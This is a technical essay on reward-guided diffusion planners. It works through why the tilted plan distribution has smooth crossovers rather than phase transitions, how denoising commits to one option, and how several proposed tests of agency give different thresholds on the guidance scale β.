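In physics, a phase transition occurs at a temperature where some quantity stops varying smoothly. The density of water drops suddenly when it boils. The magnetization of iron falls as the iron heats up, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there, so its curve bends sharply at that temperature. Since 1/β is a temperature, the average return, or the probability of some kind of plan, might also jump or bend sharply at some β.

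### Why the tilted distribution has no phase transition

The proof uses the normalizing constant, Z(β) = E_p₀[exp(βJ)]. Suppose the return always lies between −M and M.

1. Expand the exponential and average each term: Z = 1 + βE[J] + β²E[J²]/2 + … The nth term is no larger than (|β|M)ⁿ/n!, so the series converges for every β.
2. Z is never zero for real β, because exp(βJ) is at least exp(−|β|M).
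3. So log Z is analytic at every real β, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. An analytic function has derivatives of every order, so it cannot jump or bend sharply.

The average return is the first derivative of log Z, so it is smooth too. The probability of any event, such as a collision, is a fraction with Z as its denominator. The numerator is the average of exp(βJ) over all plans, with plans where the event doesn't happen counted as zero. It is smooth for the same reason Z is, so the probability is also smooth. In the gamble, the probability of the risky action rises smoothly through 50% at β = 0.264.

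The tilted distribution has crossovers, in which one kind of plan gradually replaces another. The slope of the average return with β is the variance of return, so a crossover is fastest where that variance peaks. At the fork, the peak is at β = 2.2, where the two corridors are equally likely. The probability of turning right rises gradually, from 10% at β = 0 to 90% at β = 4.4. Some priors produce no peak. If returns under the prior are Gaussian, for example, the variance is the same at every β and the average return rises in a straight line.

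### How long plans make a crossover look like a switch

Suppose a plan has N timesteps and earns a return of Ng if every step is right, but nothing if any step is wrong. Under the prior, each step is right with probability e^(−f), independently of the others, so the successful plans have a total probability of e^(−Nf). The tilt multiplies this by exp(βNg), and the log-odds of a successful plan are approximately

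N(βg − f)

Success and failure are equally likely at β = f/g, whatever the length of the plan. But N multiplies the whole expression, so the crossover narrows in proportion to 1/N. With f = 1 and g = 0.5, it is centred on β = 2:

| Timesteps N | Successful plans at β = 1.8 | Successful plans at β = 2.2 | Increase in β that takes success from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 0.88 |
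| 32 | 4% | 96% | 0.27 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 0.09 |

As N grows, log Z divided by N approaches the larger of 0 and βg − f. This limit has a corner at β = f/g, where the average return per timestep jumps from 0 to g. A true phase transition therefore appears only for infinitely long plans, and finite plans have a smooth crossover instead. Strictly speaking, water also has a smooth crossover, but a glass of water contains around 10²⁵ molecules, which makes the crossover too narrow to detect.

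We can also see the transition approaching while N is finite. Z is zero at some complex values of β, where log Z is not analytic. In this example, the zeros nearest the real line are at approximately β = f/g ± iπ/(Ng). They are 0.63 away from the line at N = 10 and 0.063 away at N = 100, and they reach it only in the limit N → ∞.

The crossover narrows as plans get longer only because the reward depends on all the steps together. If each correct step earned 0.5 regardless of the others, the tilt would act on each step separately, and the share of correct steps would rise from 59% at β = 1.8 to 64% at β = 2.2 for plans of any length. Real tasks probably lie between these cases. A walking robot earns reward at every step, but a robot in a maze may earn nothing until it reaches the goal.

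When the crossover is narrow, someone who raises the scale until something goes wrong gets hardly any warning, even though the change is mathematically smooth. Suppose the return predictor is wrong about the rare plans and they are harmful. At N = 100 and β = 1.8, only about one sampled plan in 22,000 would be harmful, so a test of a thousand plans would most likely find none. At β = 2.2, almost every plan would be harmful.

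The crossover point would also be hard to predict. With f = 1, a million recordings would on average contain less than one successful plan of 14 steps. For longer plans, f depends on how the diffusion model generalizes from its recordings.

An approximate sampler may have its crossover at a different β from the target distribution. Squared-error guidance uses the average return of the plans that a noised plan could become, and at first this average is tiny because success is rare. For N = 10 and β = 2.2, the formula derived earlier for the fork gives a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 73% under the tilt. Success would reach 50% only at β of about 1,500, and the crossover would be gradual, since β would have to rise by a factor of 22 to take success from 10% to 90%. So even if a planner's target distribution has a narrow crossover, its behaviour may not necessarily change abruptly as its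 operator raises the guidance scale.

### Kappen's delayed choice

An optimal action can change in kind even though the distribution over paths changes smoothly. Kappen (2008), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, gives an example with two targets. A particle drifts at random along a line, and its position x gains variance ν per unit of time. After a remaining time T it must pass through one of two narrow slits, at x = −1 and x = 1. The controller can push the particle, at a cost proportional to the square of the push. The optimal push is

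u = (1/T) (tanh(x/(νT)) − x)

We can check this formula by conditioning the particle's random motion on hitting a slit, which gives the distribution of optimally controlled paths.

1. A particle at x that drifts without control has a Gaussian distribution after time T, with mean x and variance νT. Comparing its density at the two slits gives the probability that a successful path ends at 1, which is w = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/(νT))).
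2. Paths that end at 1 have an average velocity of (1 − x)/T, and paths that end at −1 have an average velocity of (−1 − x)/T.
3. The optimal push is the average of these velocities, weighted by w and 1 − w. This is (2w − 1 − x)/T, and 2w − 1 equals tanh(x/(νT)).

Near the middle, the push is approximately (x/T)(1/(νT) − 1). While T is greater than 1/ν, this points back towards the middle, so the controller steers between the slits. Once T is less than 1/ν, it points outwards and the controller steers towards one of them. Kappen explains that waiting is optimal because the noise alone, with a typical spread of √(νT), is likely to carry the particle to one slit or the other. Pushing towards one slit early would waste effort, because the noise may carry the particle there anyway or move it towards the other.

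Here are some values for a particle at x = 0.5 with ν = 1:

| Time remaining T | Optimal push | Probability of ending at 1 | Positions where the push is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | 62% | 0 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 73% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 88% | −0.96, 0, 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | 98% | almost −1, 0, almost 1 |

The push and the probability both vary smoothly with T. Only the number of positions with zero push changes abruptly, from one to three at T = 1/ν, because a whole number can't change gradually. This kind of splitting is called a bifurcation, and it can happen in the solutions of an equation even when all its terms are smooth.

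The particle's destination is still uncertain at the bifurcation. At T = 1, a particle at x = 0.2 has only a 60% chance of ending at the nearer slit. The distribution of positions splits in two later than this. If the particle starts in the middle with two units of time remaining, the distribution has a single peak until T falls to 0.67.

β does not affect this example, because missing both slits has an infinite cost and hitting either one costs nothing extra. Exponentiating gives a weight of 0 or 1 at every β. The temperature in Kappen's formula is νT, which falls as the slits get closer.

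Noise can also change which route is best. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2008), Kappen describes a spider that takes a narrow bridge home when sober because it is shorter, but should walk around the lake when drunk because it might sway off the bridge. Kappen approximates the optimal control by averaging the best noise-free routes, with weights proportional to exp(−S/λ), where S is a route's cost and λ is a temperature proportional to the noise. The control is close to an even average when the noise is large, and one route dominates when it is small, with the weights varying smoothly in between. The lowest-cost noise-free route always has the largest weight, so this approximation cannot explain why the drunk spider should avoid the bridge. Kappen notes that in the spider's case the weights also depend strongly on random fluctuations around each route,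 which the approximation leaves out.

A diffusion planner's behaviour can change abruptly because of the rule it uses to choose a plan. In the earlier example, a planner that always executes the most probable plan switches from A to C at a single value of β. If the planner samples its plans instead, its average behaviour has no such jump.

### Commitment during denoising

A different kind of symmetry breaking happens while a diffusion model generates a single sample at a fixed guidance scale β. The sampler starts with noise that could become either a left turn or a right turn, and ends with one or the other. This happens at every β, including β = 0, so it does not mark a special value of β.

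Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyse it for data with two equally likely values, −1 and 1. Let the signal level a rise from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished sample. In the stochastic sampler, the average motion at first pulls every sample towards the middle. At a = √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, the middle becomes unstable and two stable positions appear, which move towards −1 and 1. They satisfy

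(1 + a²)x = 2a tanh(ax/(1 − a²))

This resembles Kappen's condition for zero push, x = tanh(x/(νT)). Raya and Ambrogioni compare it with the equation for magnetization in a simple model of a magnet.

The critical value depends on what we measure. The distribution of noised samples develops two peaks at a = 0.71, not 0.64. A deterministic sampler generates the same distribution at every noise level, but from the start it pushes samples away from the middle, so it has no critical value of this kind. In one dimension, these thresholds describe the sampler's average motion or the shape of a density, and the probability that a sample ends at 1 changes smoothly throughout.

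Whether a sample ends at −1 or 1 depends mostly on the noise near the critical time. Earlier fluctuations fade as the sampler pulls samples back, and later ones are too weak to move a sample to the other side. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this in trained image models by skipping the early part of denoising. As they skipped more of it, image quality stayed about the same up to a threshold and then fell sharply.

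Commitment can make the response to a smooth change in β look abrupt. Suppose the operator generates a plan at the fork with a deterministic sampler and exact guidance, then repeats the run with the same starting noise at higher and higher β. At some value of β, the finished plan will flip from left to right. If we simplify a plan to a single number, with right turns at the high end, the sampler preserves the order of its starting points. A starting point higher than 70% of the others then flips at β = 1.35, while one higher than only 30% flips at β = 3.04. Averaged over starting points, the share of right turns rises smoothly with β.

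### Large arrays and guided samples

Denoising does approach a true phase transition as the array grows. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) copied a partly denoised sample and finished denoising both copies with independent noise. If the copies usually end in the same class, the sample had already committed to that class. For data in two clusters, the probability of a match changed more steeply in higher dimensions. They call the change speciation and estimate that it happens when Λa² = 1, where a is the signal level and Λ is the largest variance of the data in any direction. If Λ is 100, samples commit at a signal level of about 0.1. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same regimes in models of discrete data.

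How sharp speciation looks depends on how we label the noise levels. Biroli and colleagues use a time t with a = e^(−t). In d dimensions, speciation then happens at about t = ½ log d and lasts for a roughly constant time, so it becomes sharper only relative to the length of the run. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević et al., 2026) shows that speciation does not sharpen even in relative terms when time is the noise level itself, as in another common type of diffusion model. In both descriptions, speciation covers the same noise-to-signal ratios, those within a constant factor of √d. By contrast, the crossover in β for all-or-nothing plans narrows as 1/N on the scale that the operator adjusts.

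Handke and colleagues also measured how uncertain the final class remains at each noise level in trained image models. Most classes resolved within a limited range of intermediate noise levels, but the range varied by class, with tiger sharks resolving at higher noise than paintbrushes. With prompts for a wooden chair, blue walls were settled before the presence or absence of a cat. A planner might likewise choose a corridor before the details of each step. Applying guidance throughout the run made outcomes settle at higher noise levels. The estimates rely on the model's own predictions, so errors in those predictions could distort them.

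*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes these transitions as "decision points", where features such as class are most sensitive to guidance. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) explain why guidance towards a class should stop having an effect after these points. In very high dimensions, a sample past the transition almost certainly belongs to one class, so the conditional and unconditional scores agree and the guidance scale has no difference to multiply. In their simulations with two Gaussian clusters, strong guidance overshot the target in 2 dimensions but hardly at all in 200. This assumes accurate scores and clusters that move further apart as the dimension grows. In the formula of Pfrommer and colleagues, mode collapse also varies smoothly with the guidance scale.

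Plans that turn right still differ in return, so guidance by return need not fade once a sample has settled into that corridor. Raising the guidance scale can therefore keep changing the plans within a corridor even after almost every sample takes it.

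## Does any point on the scale mark the start of agency?

Researchers have proposed several tests for agency, which give different thresholds for the same planner. A test based on adaptation puts the threshold at β = 0. A measure of goal-directedness puts it at about 2.25 in the three-trajectory example, or at 0 with a different baseline. Comparing "agent" and "device" explanations of the planner's behaviour gives about 2.1 or 3.2, depending on what the observer knows. Zero is the most defensible threshold, because it doesn't depend on a baseline or on the observer's knowledge. But just above zero, the planner starts responding to one particular return function, and that may not be enough for agency.

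*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and this section uses that definition. The calculations use the planner that chooses among trajectories A, B and C, which have prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and returns of 0, 1 and 2. They assume that the planner samples the tilted distribution exactly.

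### Would the planner adapt if the consequences changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

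For the planner, we can change the return of one trajectory, update the return function to match, and see whether the plans change. Let p be the trajectory's probability under the tilt, p = p₀ exp(βJ)/Z. The derivative of log p with respect to J is β − βp, where the second term appears because Z includes this trajectory too. Multiplying by p gives

dp/dJ = βp(1 − p)

| β | Probability of C | Response to a small change in C's return | Fall in C's probability if its return drops from 2 to −1 |
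|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 | 6 points |
| 2 | 26% | 0.38 | 26 points |
| 3 | 60% | 0.72 | 60 points |
| 5 | 94% | 0.29 | 94 points |

The procedure of Kenton and colleagues tests only whether two settings of the return lead to different distributions of plans. Any difference counts, so the planner passes at every β except zero, including negative β, where raising a trajectory's return makes that trajectory less likely.

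The procedure also checks that the system responds because its actions have consequences. We test this by giving every trajectory the same return c, so that the choice of plan no longer affects the return. The planner passes this check too, because the factor exp(βc) cancels when we normalize and changing c has no effect on the plans.

In practice, an experimenter could not detect a response very close to zero. At β = 0.01, cutting C's return from 2 to −1 lowers its probability from about 1.02% to 0.99%. Establishing the change with odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 670,000 sampled plans.

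In a graded version of the test, whether the planner is more adaptive at β = 3 or β = 5 depends on the size of the change in return. For small changes, the response peaks at 0.72 near β = 3.1 and then falls, because C already has most of the probability and can gain little more. For the large drop in the last column, the response keeps growing with β.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure labels agents correctly, but the proof assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation. At finite β, the tilted planner still sometimes chooses A, so the proof does not cover it, even though the test detects a response at every β above zero.

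### What counts as part of the planner?

The planner can adapt to a change in the world only if it receives information about that change. Operators of the four-legged robot built by Huang and colleagues can replace its reward function immediately. Diffuser instead predicts return with a trained network, so if the world changes and nobody retrains that network, guidance continues to favour the same plans at every β.

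Kenton and colleagues discuss similar cases. By their definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a heater that started cooling the room. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent once training has ended, but the training process that produced it is.

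This distinction can separate planners that generate the same distribution of plans. Suppose we use the training method that Yang, Ryu and colleagues describe to train a new denoiser that generates the β = 3 distribution without guidance. Both the guided planner and the new one choose C 60% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by these plans alone. If C's return then drops to −1 and we update the return function, the guided planner almost stops choosing C, while the new planner still chooses it 60% of the time.

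Retraining also complicates the threshold at β = 0. Suppose the operators steer the robot left at the fork because the charging dock is in the left-hand corridor, and someone moves the dock to the right-hand corridor. The operators start steering right, and an engineer records them and retrains the prior on the new recordings. The unguided planner, still at β = 0, now turns right too.

A system that includes the operators and the retraining has adapted, just as the thermostat and its designers would have, but the planner alone has not adapted if the operators are a separate part of the model. Kenton and colleagues look for each causal link by changing one variable while holding all the others fixed. If we move the dock but hold the operators' behaviour fixed, the new recordings contain the same left turns as before, and the retrained planner makes them too. The operators adapted and the planner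 copied them, as it would have copied a pointless change of habit.

Some retraining responds directly to return. Huang and colleagues fine-tune their prior on the robot's own highest-scoring runs. Changing the reward changes which runs are selected, and therefore the prior, even if no demonstrator changes behaviour. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the planner together with its training process is then an agent even at a guidance scale of zero.

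### Goal-directedness compared with random choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. Write down the choices we would expect at every level of competence. These are the distributions proportional to exp(bJ), where b can be any number.
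2. Find the b that best predicts the system's actual choices, as measured by the average log probability.
3. Subtract the average log probability that a uniform guess would achieve.

In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats. If it always does, it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

If we treat A, B and C as the options in one decision, the planner's score is

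max over b of { b E_β[J] − ln(1 + e^b + e^(2b)) } + ln 3

The best b is the one whose distribution has the same average return as the planner.

| β | Mean return | Best-fitting b | Score (nats) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | −2.29 | 0.74 | away from return |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.27 | 0.38 | away from return |
| 2 | 0.83 | −0.25 | 0.02 | away from return |
| 2.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |
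| 3 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.17 | towards return |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.79 | 0.86 | towards return |
| without limit | 2 | without limit | 1.10 | towards return |

The score is zero when the planner's mean return is 1, the same as for a uniformly random choice. This happens when A and C are equally likely, so 0.90 = 0.01e^(2β), which gives β = ½ ln 90, or about 2.25.

MacDermott and colleagues allow b to be negative, so their score is never negative. The planner therefore counts as more goal-directed without guidance, where it scores 0.74, than at β = 3. It scores 0.74 again at β = ln 90, about 4.5, where the probabilities of A, B and C are 1%, 9% and 90%, the reverse of the prior. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and that very bad performance can be as unlikely as very good performance. They also suggest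 a signed version, which is negative when a system does worse than random. For the planner, it rises steadily from −0.74 through zero at β = 2.25 to 1.10.

But the unguided planner chooses A because A is common in the recordings, not because it is avoiding return. It would still choose A 90% of the time if A had the highest return. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal can predict behaviour in one set of conditions without being the system's real goal. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish such a goal from the real one.

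The threshold of 2.25 also depends on the baseline. If we compare the planner with the prior instead of with uniform choice, and use distributions proportional to p₀ exp(bJ), the best b is β. The score is then the KL divergence from the prior, which is zero only at β = 0.

Even a uniform baseline depends on how we count the options. Suppose A stands for 90 slightly different routes, B for nine and C for one, and each route has a prior probability of 0.01. A uniform choice among these 100 routes is the same as the prior, so the zero moves to β = 0, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed. The zero can also fall below β = 0. Diffuser's unguided tower builder scored well above a random policy, so if that score is the return, only a negative β could bring its average down to the random level.

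A fixed number of nats would not make a good threshold either, because the maximum score depends on the number of options and adds up over decisions. The score also depends on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal covered one square and 18.9 when it covered four, because more policies do well at an easier task.

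### Agent or device?

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a system attributes beliefs and desires to it and predicts that it will do whatever would be rational given them. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that we can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a stricter version from Dennett, in which this must be the most efficient way to predict the system.

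We could predict that the planner will choose C, the plan with the highest return, or A, the plan the operators usually chose. Predicting C is right more often once β exceeds 2.25, where the two plans are equally likely. But at any β above zero, the best forecast uses both the recordings and the return, although the return helps only slightly when β is near zero.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to a system's observed behaviour to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. The "agent" hypothesis is that the system pursues some goal and takes the best action for it, apart from occasional random errors. The "device" hypothesis is that the system reacts to its inputs by a rule that involves no goal. The two hypotheses have equal prior probability.

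The method was tested on an object moving around a grid. It classified an object that ran in circles as almost certainly a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as almost certainly an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The method gave an object that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device.

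A simplified version of the method gives a threshold for the planner. Let the agent hypothesis be that it aims for C and succeeds 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between A and B. Let the device hypothesis be that it copies the recordings. Each observed plan then changes the log odds in favour of "agent" by

- ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89 for A
- ln(0.05/0.09) = −0.59 for B
- ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 for C.

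The average change is zero at β ≈ 2.1. An observer who sees enough plans will conclude that the planner is an agent if β is above that value, and a device if β is below it. If the observer has not seen the recordings and assumes that a device would choose at random, the threshold rises to about 3.2. Allowing the agent more errors lowers both thresholds.

Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the probability subjective. Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. With only a few possible behaviours, describing a system by its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does, so comparing the lengths of the two descriptions provides little evidence. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. For the same reason, it would classify the guided planner and the denoiser trained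 to imitate it the same way.

Another objection concerns the variety of a planner's behaviour. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses Dennett's claim that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and proposes a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sensory inputs, and Bennett doubts that a physiological description would show what these behaviours have in common. By this standard, we have little reason to mention goals when a planner always turns right at one fork, even at a very large β, and more reason when it earns reward in different ways from many starting positions.

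### Does agency require internal search?

Some accounts of agency concern what happens inside a system. Ngo's account of goal-directedness, for example, requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues describe it as much stronger than their own.

Diffuser runs the same denoising steps at every guidance scale s. Raising s from 0.1 to 10 changes only the number that multiplies the return gradient. It does not add candidate plans, lengthen the planning horizon or increase the number of calls to either network. So a criterion for agency based on internal search can at most separate s = 0 from s above zero. At s = 0, the gradient has no effect, so the program can skip computing it.

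Whether the criterion marks even that difference depends on what counts as search. If generating a possible future before acting is enough, the planner passes at every scale, including s = 0. If the planner must also evaluate that future by its return, it passes only when s is above zero.

The number of predictions the Decision Diffuser has to compute is not a reliable guide to where agency starts. It can compute only the unconditional prediction at ω = 0 and only the conditional one at ω = 1, instead of both, but nothing suggests that ω = 1 marks a change in agency.

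Other planners search more as they optimize more. Best-of-n sampling compares more plans as n grows. Rejection sampling needs more draws per plan as β rises, while exact guidance samples from the same distribution with a single run per plan. A criterion based on the amount of search could therefore count the rejection sampler as an agent but not the guided planner, even though their plans follow the same distribution.

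Dennett would treat the two alike, since the stance ignores what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues similarly point to the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without the program's tree search, and saying that it wants to win is much simpler than listing its weights. The reason to look inside is that behaviour may mislead when conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues think that inspecting a network's learned algorithms might reveal its goals more reliably, but they consider the methods for this to be at an early stage.

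### Choosing a reference frame

Abel and colleagues argue that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that is independent of the system.

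All four choices affect the planner:

- **Boundary.** Including the operators and the retraining process in the system can make it adaptive at β = 0.
- **Source of action.** Depending on which variables we put in the causal model, a right turn may originate in the planner or in the engineer who wrote the reward function.
- **Goal.** Every system fits some goal. At β = 0 the planner perfectly fits the goal of reproducing its recordings, so we need a rule for which goals are meaningful.
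- **Adaptation.** The planner generates different plans from different starting states. We can count this as adaptation, or as a fixed rule for turning states into plans.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as one possible principle. If some frames predict behaviour better than others, the choice is not entirely arbitrary. A threshold can also be exact even if it depends on the frame. If the system is the sampler plus an up-to-date return function, and any response to changed returns counts as agency, the threshold is exactly zero.

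### Degree, stakes or something else

If agency comes in degrees, no point on the scale has to mark its start. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this view in AI research to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 described a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to what the agent perceives, and initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. MacDermott and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and see the continuity of their measure as an advantage.

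The main argument for this view is that the tilted distribution changes smoothly with β. If agency began at β = 2.25, the planner would be an agent at 2.26 but not at 2.24. An observer would need to see about 22,000 plans to tell these two settings apart with odds of 20 to 1. It is hard to see why such a small difference should decide whether something is an agent.

If agency comes in degrees, we must specify what is being measured, because continuous measures can rank the same two planners differently. By the unsigned measure of MacDermott and colleagues, the planner is more goal-directed at β = 0 than at β = 3, while the signed measure reverses the order. The planner responds more to small changes in return at β = 3 than at β = 5, but more to large changes at β = 5. Even though these measures are continuous, β = 0 is not an arbitrary boundary, because it is the only point where the response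 to return is exactly zero.

Others may want a threshold for practical reasons, such as deciding when a planner needs closer supervision. They could then set it according to the stakes. Suppose C's predicted return might be badly wrong. If an operator can accept only a 5% chance of choosing C, β must stay below 0.89. If C would be only a nuisance and the operator can accept a 50% chance, the limit rises to ln 15, or about 2.71. This approach gives a definite number and makes the reasons for it explicit. It also fits Abel and colleagues' view that we have to choose a frame, if the purpose of the judgement can guide that choice.

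However, a limit on risk is not necessarily a threshold for agency. An engineer can set a maximum load for a bridge in the same way, though a bridge is not an agent at any load. If stakes determined agency, the same planner with the same β could be an agent in a hospital but not in a simulator. We could instead say that the stakes determine how much agency to tolerate, but we would still need a separate way to measure agency.

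A third view is that β measures only the strength of optimization, while agency depends on something else. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes agents as autonomous systems for which things can be "up to them", always within a changing framework of influences. It also discusses the philosopher Helen Steward, who argues that agency is incompatible with a fully determined world and that most if not all animals have it. Changing β does not affect whether the world is determined, and it does not let the planner choose its own reward function, which a person still sets at β = 5.

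The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so no single positive value can mark the start of agency in all planners. Behaviour can also look purposeful without guidance, since a planner that copies purposeful demonstrators already behaves this way at β = 0.

But β still matters. The planner at β = 5 would stop choosing C if C no longer gave a high return, and the planner at β = 0 would not, although both have the same networks and run the same steps. A definition of agency that ignored this difference would be much less useful for predicting behaviour. We can also test whether a planner responds to a changed return, but it is unclear what experiment could show that a choice is up to the planner. The most defensible version of the third view therefore treats this response as necessary for pursuing a given return, but not as sufficient for agency. On this version, a β above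 zero produces the response, but raising β further does not add whatever else agency requires.
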